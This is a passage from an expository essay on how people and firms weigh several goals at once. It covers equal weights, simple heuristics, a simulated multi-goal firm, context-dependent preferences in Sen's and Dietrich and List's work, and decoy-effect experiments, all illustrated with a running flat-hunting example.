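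He does cite measurements of attention in real markets. One study found that people give taxes a weight of only 0.35 in their decisions. Another found that car buyers give fuel prices a weight of 0.72, though a third study of car buyers could not rule out full attention. These figures support partial attention, but an average of 0.35 could come from everyone noticing about a third of the tax or from about a third of people noticing all of it.

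### Equal weights

An agent who considers every goal can still avoid working out the weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes examined what is lost by doing so in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He considered formulas that rescale the predictors to have the same spread and then add them up. The user needs to know only whether more of each predictor is better or worse.

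In one of his examples, the task was to predict the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten measures. Human judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 of regression weights estimated on some of the students and tested on the others. In another example, which used a personality test to tell neurotic patients from psychotic ones, regression weights did better, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. That data set had 861 patients, enough to estimate the regression weights quite accurately.

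Dawes's formulas predicted an outcome that someone could check, but the flat-hunter's weights describe her own preferences, and no later event will show which weights are correct. Equal weights can still work well for her if flats that do well on one goal tend to do well on the others, because almost any positive weights then produce a similar ranking.

How much this matters is easy to calculate for two goals. Suppose their scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, and the agent's true weights are ¾ and ¼. The correlation between her true totals and the equally weighted totals is

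√[(1 + r)/2] ÷ √(0.625 + 0.375r)

| Correlation between the goals | Correlation between the totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

Equal weights therefore do worst when the options that serve one goal well serve the other badly. This is usually the case once an agent has removed the dominated options.

For flats A, B and C, giving commute and rent equal weight implies an exchange rate of €400 for 30 minutes, or €13.33 a minute. A and B then tie, and if she tosses a coin she loses €50 on average, since B is €100 better for her. If flat E comes on the market at a rent of €1,800, the range of rents doubles, equal weights imply €26.67 a minute, and she would choose A. Someone who uses equal weights still has to choose the scales, and that choice determines the exchange rate, just as choosing weights would have.

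### Choosing by one goal or a few

A more drastic shortcut is to decide by a single consideration and ignore the rest. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested one such rule, "take the best", on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The rule is to check the cues one at a time, starting with the one that most often points to the right answer, and decide by the first cue on which the two options differ.

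On the data used to fit the rules, regression was right in 77% of comparisons and take-the-best in 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right in 71%, equal weights in 69% and regression in 68%. Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues on average, while the other two rules used all the cues, an average of 7.7.

The differences in accuracy are small, but a rule that ignored two thirds of the information still lost no accuracy. This is probably because regression must estimate a weight for every cue, and in a small sample some of those estimates reflect chance patterns in the data. The rule's advantage should therefore shrink as the sample grows. It also depends on the cues overlapping, because a second cue that mostly repeats the first adds little.

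When cues can only be present or absent, checking them one at a time and deciding on the first difference always gives the same choice as a weighted sum if each cue's weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, the later cues together can never outweigh the first one that differs.

When the menu is flats A, B and C, the flat-hunter can look at rent alone and correctly choose B, while equal weights leave her with a tie. When flat D is added, she still chooses B if she looks at rent alone, although D is €150 better. Equal weights now lead her to D, which gets 54 points, while no other flat gets more than 33. Which shortcut works depends on the menu, and she can't tell which one suits hers without knowing roughly what her weights are.

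### A simulated firm with up to eight goals

Firms have the same problem on a larger scale. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager who has to maximise several things at once cannot make a reasoned decision, and that the result will be confusion. Yet Marshall Meyer reported in 2002 that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures of performance. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) used a computer simulation to study how having several goals affects a firm and how it might cope.

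The simulated firm has between one and eight goals and makes 24 decisions, each with two possible answers. Every answer affects every goal. The program draws each effect at random between 0 and 1, separately for each goal, so the goals are only weakly correlated. The firm's performance on a goal is the average effect of its 24 current answers on that goal, and its overall performance is the average across its goals. A firm with random answers scores about 0.5.

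In each period, a randomly chosen department tries reversing one decision. It keeps the change only if at least one of the firm's goals improves and none gets worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each simulation for 250 periods and averaged the results of 250 runs.

They began with a simple organisation, in which the effect of one decision doesn't depend on any other. It reached a performance of about 0.66 with one goal and about 0.58 with two, and with eight it never improved on the status quo. To explain why, they describe a salesperson who could sell a customer the current product today, although the customer would be happier with a new one that comes out in six months. Selling now helps this year's sales but harms customer satisfaction, while waiting risks losing the customer to a competitor. The more goals she has, the more likely any action is to harm one of them.

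They then added 120 links between decisions, so that the effect of one depended on the answers to others. This complex organisation did slightly better than the simple one with one, two or four goals, but with eight it too was stuck. Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three remedies on it:

- The whole firm followed one goal and ignored the rest.
- Each of the four departments, with six decisions apiece, got its own goals: one each when there were four, and two each when there were eight.
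- The firm took the goals in turn, switching every 63 periods with four goals and every 32 with eight.

Richard Cyert and James March had described the third approach in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), arguing that firms deal with conflicting goals by attending to them one after another. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Under Ryoichi Kawai, the company concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, on expansion abroad for most of the 1970s, on costs again at the end of that decade, and then on widening its range of products.

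All three remedies helped the firm improve again, although it was still judged on all its goals. They worked about equally well with four goals, and dividing the goals among departments worked best with eight. When the firm took goals in turn, its overall performance fell sharply at each switch, because changes that helped the new goal undid some of its progress on the old one. With only 32 periods for each goal, it also had little time to improve on it before the next switch.

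Following a single goal worked best when the goals were positively correlated, since the others improved along with it. When the goals were negatively correlated, following one hurt the rest, and taking them in turn was better. The general pattern held with 16, 32 or 60 decisions, with up to 16 goals, and when the managers occasionally changed a quarter of all decisions at once. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that managers with limited rationality do better with an incomplete list of goals than with a complete one.

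### What adding up would achieve

This conclusion depends on managers being unable to combine the effects of a decision into one number. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that if managers could do this, the problem would be trivial and many of the results would not hold. They give no figure for managers who can, but we can calculate one for the simple organisation.

Reversing a decision replaces one random effect with another on every goal. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by ⅓ on average. If any of G goals can veto a change, a reversal gets through with a probability of 1/2ᴳ, and it then raises every goal's share from that decision by ⅓ on average. The firm therefore ends up at

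½ + 1/(3 × 2ᴳ)

This gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.501 for eight, which fits the simulated results.

Suppose the firm has eight goals and follows only one. That goal rises to 0.67 and the other seven stay at about 0.50, so the average is 0.52. A manager who adds up instead compares each answer's average effect on all eight goals. These averages differ by only about 0.116, because good and bad effects partly cancel out. Half the time the firm already has the better answer, so the expected gain is half that difference, or about 0.058, and average performance reaches 0.56. Adding up therefore improves average performance almost three times as much as following one goal.

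The other two remedies also give 0.52 when decisions are independent. If the firm takes goals in turn, each decision ends up suiting the goal a manager last used to judge it. If a department has two goals, fewer changes are acceptable on both, but each accepted change helps twice as many goals. The remedies distribute the same gain differently among the goals, so the advantage of dividing goals among departments in the complex organisation probably comes from the links between decisions.

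The calculation also works for managers who consider some of the eight goals and ignore the rest.

| Goals considered, out of eight | Performance if any of them can veto | Performance if managers add them up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| 8 | 0.501 | 0.558 |

With vetoes, considering more than two goals makes the firm worse off, so it should ignore most of them. With addition, every further goal helps, but each helps less than the one before, and considering four of the eight goals brings 71% of the possible gain. If measuring each goal is expensive, a manager who can add perfectly might still stop at four, for the reason Gabaix gives.

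Ethiraj and Levinthal defend the vetoes as realistic by citing research on mental accounting, which found that people keep separate budgets for things like food and entertainment and have trouble combining even sums of money. They also cite Dawes's finding that simple formulas beat expert judgment. This is good evidence that people add up badly, but not that they reject every change that harms any goal. A manager with a poor sense of the weights would still accept a change that helped seven goals a lot and hurt the eighth slightly. A firm could also use a formula to combine the goals, if formulas do this better than experts.

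A firm that rejects every change that sets back one of its goals can get stuck, but a rough range of exchange rates between the goals is enough to avoid this. Ethiraj and Levinthal could reply that no formula can combine goals without a common unit. A restructuring might aim to cut costs, speed up decisions, remove layers of management and make people more accountable, and few managers could say how much of the other goals they would give up for more accountability. But the firm can still accept any change that is an improvement at every rate it finds reasonable. This rule allows all the changes that would survive a veto, and usually some others.

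They also present the vetoes as a form of Herbert Simon's satisficing. The resemblance is partial, because the simulation sets each goal's threshold at the goal's current level. A firm satisfied with somewhat less on some goals could give up a little on those to gain more on others.

### Evidence from firms

Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What Do Multiple Objectives Really Mean for Performance?*, tested whether pursuing multiple goals hurts performance, using data on the objectives and results of French manufacturers. For most objectives, but not all, a firm did better on a measure when that measure was one of its objectives, and worse the more other objectives it pursued at the same time.

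The result agrees with the simulation, but it would also appear if the managers added up perfectly. In the calculation above, a firm that adds up improves by 0.167 on its goal when it has only one, but by 0.058 on each goal when it has eight, because the same decisions have to serve all eight. The firm would still do worse overall if it dropped goals it cares about. Showing that French firms had too many objectives would require comparing their performance on everything they cared about and allowing for the possibility that firms in difficulty adopt more objectives.

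The same research found a benefit in pursuing goals together. Sengul reports in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that performance on two measures, such as efficiency and quality, moves together more closely when a firm pursues both at once than when it pursues them separately. He suggests that pursuing both helps firms discover changes that are good for both, such as a new process that improves quality without making production less efficient. A veto would have a similar effect, since it allows only changes that help every goal. So although a veto blocks progress when such changes are rare, it may be useful where a firm can find them by looking harder.

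Sengul reports that extra goals did less harm in firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay, and more in firms that relied on information technology for coordination. Based on his research on companies with both commercial and social aims, he recommends keeping the aims together when one activity serves both, and giving them to specialised units when separate activities serve them. Dividing goals among departments therefore works well only if the departments' decisions don't interfere much with one another. Ethiraj and Levinthal found the same when they linked their departments more tightly.

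Taking goals in turn can cause its own problem if firms always turn to whichever goal is furthest behind. *Oscillations in Organizational Attention*, a 2026 conference poster by Liu, Mahmoud and colleagues, simulates an organisation that moves resources towards the goal with the larger shortfall. The resources take time to have an effect. The allocation settles down when work on each goal helps the other, but if it harms the other, the organisation keeps shifting resources back and forth as each goal falls behind in turn. The poster models only two goals and doesn't yet include a fixed order of priority, so it can't show whether a planned schedule like Komatsu's would avoid the problem.

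### Whether people really ignore goals

Some psychological evidence suggests that pursuing one goal makes people think less readily of their others. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski called this "goal shielding" in *Forgetting All Else* (2002), which reports six studies. After a brief reminder of a goal they were committed to, people recognised words connected with their other goals more slowly, and the slowdown was greater the more committed they were.

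This makes it easier to see how someone intent on a short commute could forget to ask about the size of a flat. But a delay in recognising a word only measures how readily a goal comes to mind. Someone who takes a moment longer to think of space might still give it full weight when she sees the floor plan.

Choice surveys provide evidence closer to actual decisions. Researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as flats with different rents and commutes, and use their choices to estimate how much each attribute matters to them. Respondents often appear to ignore one or more attributes, a pattern called attribute non-attendance.

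Assuming that every respondent considered every goal can distort the estimates. Suppose four in five respondents would pay €10 more in rent for each minute cut from their commute, and the rest value a shorter commute just as highly but ignore the rent. An analyst who makes this assumption will estimate an average weight for rent that is about a fifth too low, and conclude that people would pay roughly €12.50 a minute.

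He could ask the respondents which attributes they ignored, or infer it from their choices by fitting a model in which some people have a weight of exactly zero for an attribute. The two methods often give different results. Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi, who asked Swedes in 2010 to value environmental goals, found evidence that some of those who said they had ignored an attribute had not done so. Hess and Hensher reported in the same year that the attributes respondents said they had ignored did not always match those inferred from their choices.

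One explanation is that people say they ignored an attribute when it mattered only a little to them. Statistical models can produce a similar error. A model that allows only a weight of zero and one common positive weight will assign zero to many people whose weights are small. Hess and colleagues showed this in a 2013 paper called *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*. When they let the positive weight vary from person to person, the estimated share of people who ignored an attribute fell considerably.

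Survey design adds to the confusion. If the rents in a survey differ by only €20, a respondent may sensibly disregard them, and her answers will look like those of someone who doesn't care about money. A choice between two flats that differ only in rent, and by much more than €20, would distinguish these two kinds of respondent. But survey designers tend to avoid such questions because one option dominates the other, so they learn nothing about exchange rates from the answer.

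## Three ways context changes a preference

A person who ignores a goal in one choice may count it in the next. Suppose a flat-hunter chooses flat B on Monday and turns it down on Friday, though A, B and C are still available at the same rents. She may have had a pay rise, so that saving €400 a month no longer makes up for an extra hour of travel a day. A friend with little money may have joined the search, so she wants to leave the cheapest flat to him. Or on Friday she may have compared the flats on a map that showed journey times but no rents.

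The pay rise changes her exchange rate between time and money, although she values free time and spending money as she did before. The friend gives her a reason based on B's position among the options rather than on the flat itself. The map leads her to ignore a goal completely. Unlike these three changes, a new range of rents changes her swing weights but not her preferences.

### A fixed valuation with a changing exchange rate

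Another flat-hunter cares about the commute and the rent only because they determine her free hours on a working day, x, and the money she has left each month, y, in hundreds of euros. She values each combination at √x + √y. This total rises at a rate of 1/(2√x) as x increases and 1/(2√y) as y increases, so a small gain in x is worth √(y/x) times the same gain in y.

| Free hours a day | Money left each month | √x + √y | Worth of a small gain in x, relative to the same gain in y | What she would pay for a minute off the commute |
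|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900 | 4 | 3 | €10.00 |
| 4 | €400 | 4 | 1 | €3.33 |
| 9 | €100 | 4 | ⅓ | €1.11 |

The last column assumes that she travels twice a day, so a minute off the commute gives her two minutes a day. She is equally well off in all three rows, but she would pay nine times as much for each minute off her commute in the top row as in the bottom one. Her weights are the same in every row, because √x + √y is a weighted sum of curved scores with equal weights. An analyst who asked for her exchange rate in both the top and bottom rows might still report that her priorities had changed.

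A change in her circumstances can also change which flat she takes. Suppose B leaves her one free hour a day and €900 a month, while A leaves her two hours and €500. If a flat's score is the square root of the hours plus the square root of the money in hundreds of euros, B scores √1 + √9 = 4 and A scores √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65, so she takes B. After a pay rise of €2,700 a month, B scores √1 + √36 = 7 and A scores √2 + √32 ≈ 7.07, so she takes A.

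Satiation works the same way, with the amount already eaten in place of hours or euros. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences look circular, but each belongs to a different state, and someone who has just eaten lamb gets little from more of it.

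Progress towards a goal can raise or lower the exchange rate. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, a paper on charitable giving, cites research showing that people often try harder the closer they are to a goal, and other research showing that they ease off once they think they have made enough progress. The formula √x + √y can represent only the easing off, because each unit of x adds less than the one before. If she valued combinations at x² + y² instead, a small gain in y at (1, 9) would be worth nine times as much as the same gain in x, and she would favour whichever goal was already ahead. Saving for a deposit is a little like this, since €2,900 does not secure a flat that requires €3,000.

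Deadlines change a preference by limiting what a person can still achieve. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* defines deadline pressure as the work remaining on a goal divided by the time left. Someone with 30 hours of packing to do in ten days has to pack for three hours a day. If she does nothing for the first five days, she has to pack for six hours a day after that. The paper proposes that people value effort more as this pressure rises, because only effort will get them to the goal in time.

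A deadline can also reverse the order of priority between two goals. As a deadline approaches, people less often give priority to the goal that is further behind, according to research cited in *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*. This can happen even if the value they place on each goal stays the same. Suppose a departing tenant will lose €500 if she hasn't finished repainting and another €500 if she hasn't finished cleaning. Each job takes ten hours, and she has done eight hours of painting and two of cleaning. With ten hours left, she can finish both, so an hour of either is equally useful. With five hours left, she can finish only the painting, so an hour of cleaning is worth nothing to her. People may also have other reasons for abandoning the goal that is behind.

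Since a valuation can curve in either direction, this kind of explanation could fit almost any single change of mind. But it predicts that someone who returns to the same position will return to the same exchange rate. Some animal evidence complicates that prediction. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reports that the preferences of starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers depended on the state they were in when they first learned about a food source. Two animals that are equally hungry now could therefore choose differently because one was hungrier in the past, and a formula that contains only the present position doesn't account for this difference.

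### Properties that relate an option to its context

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't judge whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. His example of a polite dinner guest, quoted at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), shows how context can change what someone chooses even when her values stay the same.

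A guest wants the last apple in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking it would be rude. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x stand for taking nothing, and let y and z stand for taking each of the two apples. She chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. No single ranking of x, y and z produces both choices, because the first requires x to rank above y and the second requires y to rank above x.

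Apple y is equally ripe and tasty in both cases, but it is the last apple only when z isn't there. The guest cares on both occasions whether an apple is the last one. Similarly, the flat-hunter leaves the cheapest flat to her poor friend. When the choice is between A, B and C, she leaves him B and takes C, which is better than A by €30. If a flat with a 90-minute commute then comes up for €850, B is no longer the cheapest, and she takes B.

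Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one may not choose from it. For Sen's guest, the pair is the menu {x, y} and the apple y. She then chooses the best permitted option according to a fixed preference that ranks an apple above nothing. This restores a single ranking, but the norm must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. It is therefore a strict limit that she cannot weigh against her hunger.

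A menu can also affect a choice by giving the agent information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing the items on the menu from their consequences. The person prefers tea in a house free of cocaine to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in a house where people take it. The offer changes her beliefs about which kind of house it is, but not how she values the outcomes or which things she cares about. She doesn't object to the menu itself, so the offer would make no difference if she already knew about the acquaintance's habits.

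### Properties that come in and out of consideration

In other cases the context determines which goals the agent considers. While the flat-hunter is looking at a map that doesn't show rents, she gives low rent a weight of zero. She gives that goal weight again when she opens a spreadsheet that lists the rents.

Dietrich and List use four cakes to illustrate how the properties an agent considers can change her preference. The cakes cover every combination of sweet or not and healthy or not. The agent ranks these combinations in a fixed order: sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither. When she considers both properties, she prefers the cake that is only healthy to the one that is only sweet. When she considers only sweetness, her preference between those two reverses. When she considers neither property, she is indifferent between all four cakes.

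*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) develops this idea into a framework for explaining choices. The framework distinguishes agents like Sen's guest, who care about how an option relates to its context, from agents whose context changes what they care about. A context is a menu plus any other circumstances the researcher includes, such as background music or whether the agent is drunk. A property belongs to an option in a context, and there are three kinds of property.

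| Kind of property | Depends on | Example with yoghurts | Example with flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option property | The option alone | Low-fat | Has a lift |
| Relational property | The option and the context | The cheapest on display | The cheapest on the menu |
| Context property | The context alone | Music is playing in the shop | It is raining during the viewings |

The framework explains an agent's choices with two things. The salience function M gives, for each context K, the set M(K) of properties that the agent takes into account there. A fixed preference, written ≽, ranks bundles of properties. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, the agent perceives x as the bundle

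x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which contains only the salient ones. She chooses x if x_K ≽ y_K for every option y on the menu.

Dietrich and List call an agent's motivation "context-variant" if M(K) differs between contexts, as it does for the flat-hunter with the map. They call it "context-related" if M(K) ever includes a relational or context property, as it does for Sen's guest. An agent's motivation can be both or neither.

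M(K) must also be the same in any two contexts that have the same context properties. So a researcher who thinks that someone's attention has shifted must be able to point to a change in the context.

A researcher needs neither kind of context-dependence to model the flat-hunter who values free time and money at √x + √y, provided he describes each flat by the hours and euros it would leave her with. An outcome is then something like "two free hours and €500", and her ranking of such outcomes never changes. If he describes the flats only by commute and rent, her pay rise becomes part of the context and her preference appears to depend on it.

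### Four guests and a basket of fruit

Dietrich and List illustrate the framework with four guests who choose from a basket of apples, bananas and chocolate-covered pears. A fruit's size (big, medium or small) is an option property. A choice is polite if the fruit isn't the last of its kind in the basket, which is a relational property. Whether the basket contains any chocolate-covered fruit is a context property.

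- Bonnie always takes the largest fruit.
- Pauline takes the largest fruit that she can take politely. If every fruit is the last of its kind, she takes the largest.
- Coco takes any fruit when there is no chocolate in the basket. The smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and he then takes the largest fruit.
- William chooses like Pauline when there is no chocolate, but its smell makes him lose his inhibitions, and he then chooses like Bonnie.

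Suppose the basket contains two small apples and one big banana, and the host then adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

| Guest | Salient without chocolate | Choice without chocolate | Salient with chocolate | Choice with chocolate | Kind of motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Size | Banana | Neither |
| Pauline | Size, politeness | Apple | Size, politeness | Apple | Context-related |
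| Coco | Nothing | Any fruit | Size | Banana | Context-variant |
| William | Size, politeness | Apple | Size | Banana | Both |

Pauline ranks every polite choice above every impolite one, and within each group she prefers bigger to smaller. She perceives an apple as "small and polite" and the banana as "big", so she takes an apple. William has the same ranking. Once he smells chocolate, he ignores politeness and perceives an apple as just "small", so he prefers the banana even though his ranking hasn't changed. Until the pear arrives, Coco perceives every fruit as the same empty bundle of properties, so he has no reason to choose one over another.

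Pauline's example also shows how this differs from Bossert and Suzumura's treatment of norms. When the basket contains one apple and one banana, a norm against taking the last fruit of its kind would rule out both, and their model does not allow a norm to rule out every option. Under her ranking, Pauline would still take the larger fruit.

A researcher who has identified the right properties can predict choices from baskets he has never seen. He can expect Bonnie to take a big mango over a small apple even if she has never been offered a mango. But if he has only observed William when there was no chocolate, he will assume that William has the same preferences as Pauline and wrongly predict his choice at a party with chocolate. Dietrich and List warn that the observed contexts have to be varied enough to reveal such influences.

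### The three axioms

This kind of explanation fits only choices that satisfy Dietrich and List's three axioms. The researcher first lists the properties that might matter, and the axioms apply to bundles of properties from that list. In plain words, the axioms are as follows.

1. If two options on a menu have the same properties in that context, the agent chooses both or neither. (Choosing both means that she is willing to take either.)
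2. If two contexts offer the same bundles of properties, she chooses the same bundles in both.
3. Suppose that for every bundle available in a context, she has somewhere chosen a certain bundle when that other bundle was also available. If the chosen bundle is available in this context too, she chooses it here.

The third axiom implies the second. Dietrich and List prove that a salience function and a fixed preference can explain an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy the first and third axioms.

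William's choices show why the list of properties matters. Suppose the researcher lists size and politeness but not the presence of chocolate. When the basket contains the pear, William chooses "big" although "small and polite" is available. The third axiom then implies that he should also choose "big" when the basket contains only the banana and the two apples, but he takes an apple. The explanation fails until the researcher adds chocolate to the list.

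The axioms rule out nothing if the list of properties is too detailed. For example, if it includes "being this particular banana in this particular basket", every bundle occurs in only one context, so any choices satisfy the axioms. Dietrich and List accept this and ask researchers to list only properties that could plausibly matter to the agent. They point out that the standard theory has the same weakness, because a researcher who treats the same fruit in two baskets as two different options can fit a ranking to any choices. This is a fair reply, but any test of the framework still partly tests the researcher's judgement about which properties could plausibly matter.

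### Comparison with a weighted sum

For these guests, one can write the framework as a weighted sum in which context turns each weight on or off. A fruit gets 3 points if the guest can take it politely, plus 2 if it is big, 1 if it is medium or 0 if it is small. These points reproduce Pauline's whole ranking, from 5 for a big fruit that she can take politely down to 0 for a small one that she can't. William uses the same points, except that politeness earns 0 when he smells chocolate.

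The framework is more general than a weighted sum, because an agent can rank bundles without adding points. It can represent the flat-hunter who will pay less for a short commute if she has room for a desk. No weighted sum of commute, rent and space can fit her preferences. The framework also specifies when a goal stops counting and when it counts again, whereas with an ordinary weighted sum, whoever sets the weights has to decide this.

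The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the framework as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, the theory behind weighted sums, with some added flexibility. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, he notes that explaining menu-dependent choices doesn't require this flexibility. He is right about Pauline, who always considers the same properties, so an analyst could add politeness to a fixed list of goals and score every fruit on it. The salience function is needed only for people like Coco and William, if one doesn't want to treat the presence of chocolate as something they care about.

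The framework can't directly represent degrees, because an option either has a property or doesn't. A rent of €1,220 has to be a separate property from a rent of €1,221, and the ranking has to include every such level. This is clumsy but possible, and Dietrich and List themselves use a separate property for each possible distance from a reference point. A greater limitation is that a property is either salient or not, so the framework can't represent an agent who gives a goal half her usual attention.

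In the main example, the flat-hunter will pay €10 for each minute off the commute and ranks the flats B, C, A. Suppose a delayed train makes her give less attention to rent, so that each euro counts for only 0.7 of its usual value. She would now pay €14.29 a minute and rank the flats A, B, C. Switching whole goals on and off can't produce this order. If she ignores rent, she ranks the flats A, C, B, and if she ignores the commute, she ranks them B, C, A, as she does when she considers both. Gabaix's model can easily produce the new order because it lets attention take any value from 0 to 1. Dietrich and List could reproduce it by making the delayed train a salient property and ranking each flat differently with and without it, but that would wrongly imply that she cares about the train when she compares flats.

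### Redefining the options

A critic might say that the researcher could keep the standard theory by defining each option as the bundle of salient properties the agent perceives in it. Sen's guest would then choose between "a spare apple", "the last apple" and "nothing", and one ranking would explain all her choices. Dietrich and List give three replies to this objection.

- The researcher doesn't know in advance how the agent perceives the options. He can at most infer it from her choices, so he can't use it to describe the choices he is trying to explain.
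- The agent may perceive the same option through different properties in different contexts. The option is something the researcher can observe, while salience is part of his explanation.
- The same option can have different relational properties in different contexts. A slice of cake may be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another. Treating it as two slices loses the obvious sense in which it is the same one.

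The first two replies are convincing when the aim is to explain or predict someone else's behaviour, but less so for a person making her own decision. Sen's guest knows that she considers taking the last apple rude, so she can list it as a separate option. The third reply shows that redefining the options loses information, but a careful critic could keep the loss small. As Dietrich and List report, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2011 to build only some of the context into the options. For Pauline, this would mean recording only one fact about the basket, whether it holds another fruit of the same kind. The researcher still has to decide which information to include, and this is the same judgement he makes when he lists the properties.

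### What makes a property count as selected

Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List's work of what it means for the context to select one property rather than another. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. One researcher could say that taste is the only salient property, while another could say that the only salient property is the colour of the cup and that the drinker prefers red to blue. Both would predict the same choice.

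He suggests that Dietrich and List could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference, which excludes the cup. But they also want to say that an agent's reasons are her salient properties, and that claim explains nothing if salience is already defined by reasons.

Some reasons also don't fit the framework. A person walking in the rain carries an umbrella because it is raining. But when she compares staying dry with an umbrella and getting wet without one, it is raining in both cases, and she cares about being dry. Schwarz concludes that some reasons concern what ultimately matters to the agent, such as being dry, while others, such as the rain, indicate which option will achieve it. He thinks the framework models only the first kind.

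Dietrich and List partly answer the example of the cups. For contexts that offer only two bundles, they define a property as "revealed motivationally salient" if adding it to one of the bundles, or removing it, can change the agent's choice while the context properties stay the same. The researcher could serve both drinks in blue cups. If the drinker still takes the coffee, and swapping colours never changes the choice in other pairs either, colour isn't salient by this test. The definition doesn't mention reasons, so it avoids the circle. But it requires varying one property at a time, and some properties are hard to separate. If every flat near the flat-hunter's office is also in an old building, the researcher can't tell from her choices whether she wants a short commute or high ceilings.

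Coco seems to start caring about size when he smells chocolate. But his choices also fit an explanation in which he always considers both size and the presence of chocolate, is indifferent between all fruits when there is no chocolate, and ranks them by size when there is. On this explanation, his motivation is context-related rather than context-variant. Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation in which the salient properties vary, another with a constant set of salient properties predicts exactly the same choices. So even a complete record of choices isn't enough to tell whether someone cares about the context or has their attention shifted by it.

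To choose between such explanations, Dietrich and List suggest preferring small sets of salient properties that change little between contexts. They also suggest using evidence other than choices, such as verbal reports or measurements of the brain's response to a property. They suspect that people can report what they are considering more reliably than what made them consider it. The criteria can conflict. Explaining Coco's choices with a constant set of properties is simpler in one respect, but it requires him to think about chocolate every time he picks an apple.

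New contexts can also help tell these explanations apart. If Coco pays attention to size because the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, he should also take the largest fruit when a long walk has made him hungry and there is no chocolate in the room, but if he only cares about size when chocolate is on offer, the walk should make no difference.

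## Experiments on preferences that shift with context

To test how context affects people's choices, researchers usually give similar groups sets of options that differ in one respect, then compare the share of each group that chooses a given option. If everyone traded off their goals at fixed rates, adding a flat that nobody wants, for example, would not change the share of people who choose each of the other flats.

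### Adding an option that nobody wants

Flat E in the main example has the same commute and size as A but costs €400 more in rent. A dominates E, but B doesn't, because E is 30 minutes nearer to work. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested whether adding an option like E makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it. Later researchers called this shift the attraction effect. An option like E is called the decoy, one like A the target, and one like B the competitor.

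In the experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had only two attributes. In one example, the target was a six-pack of beer that cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Huber and colleagues placed the decoy in four positions.

| Decoy in the beer example | Effect on the menu | Target's average gain across all products |
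|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Widens the range of quality | 13 points |
| $1.80, quality 30 | Widens it further | 13 points |
| $2.20, quality 50 | Adds a price between the other two | 4 points |
| $2.20, quality 40 | Does both | 8 points |

Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy, but the target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The average gain across all 24 was 9 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The results were uneven, though. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% with one decoy but fell to 35% with another, and the average gain for lotteries was only 2 points.

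These results violate regularity, a condition that most models of choice at the time assumed. Regularity holds that adding an option can't make anyone more likely to choose one of the existing options. Some exceptions were already known. For example, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes more likely to order the lobster when the restaurant adds something more expensive. Like the guest who won't take the last apple, this diner cares about a relational property, in this case whether a dish is the most expensive on the menu. The students didn't need a rule of this kind to prefer the target.

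A comparison between groups can't show which individuals changed their minds, so Huber and colleagues asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later without the decoys. In 109 cases, a student chose the target one time and the competitor the other. The student chose the target when the decoy was present in 69 of these cases, and the competitor when it was present in the other 40. The target's overall share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues think the effect was weaker here because some students repeated their earlier answers. The 40 changes opposite to the predicted effect also show that people often change their answers for reasons unrelated to the decoy.

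Huber and colleagues offered several explanations. A low-quality decoy might make the quality difference between the other two options look smaller. People might also compare options in pairs and count wins. When the options are A, B and E, A beats E outright, while every comparison involving B is a trade-off.

### The middle option

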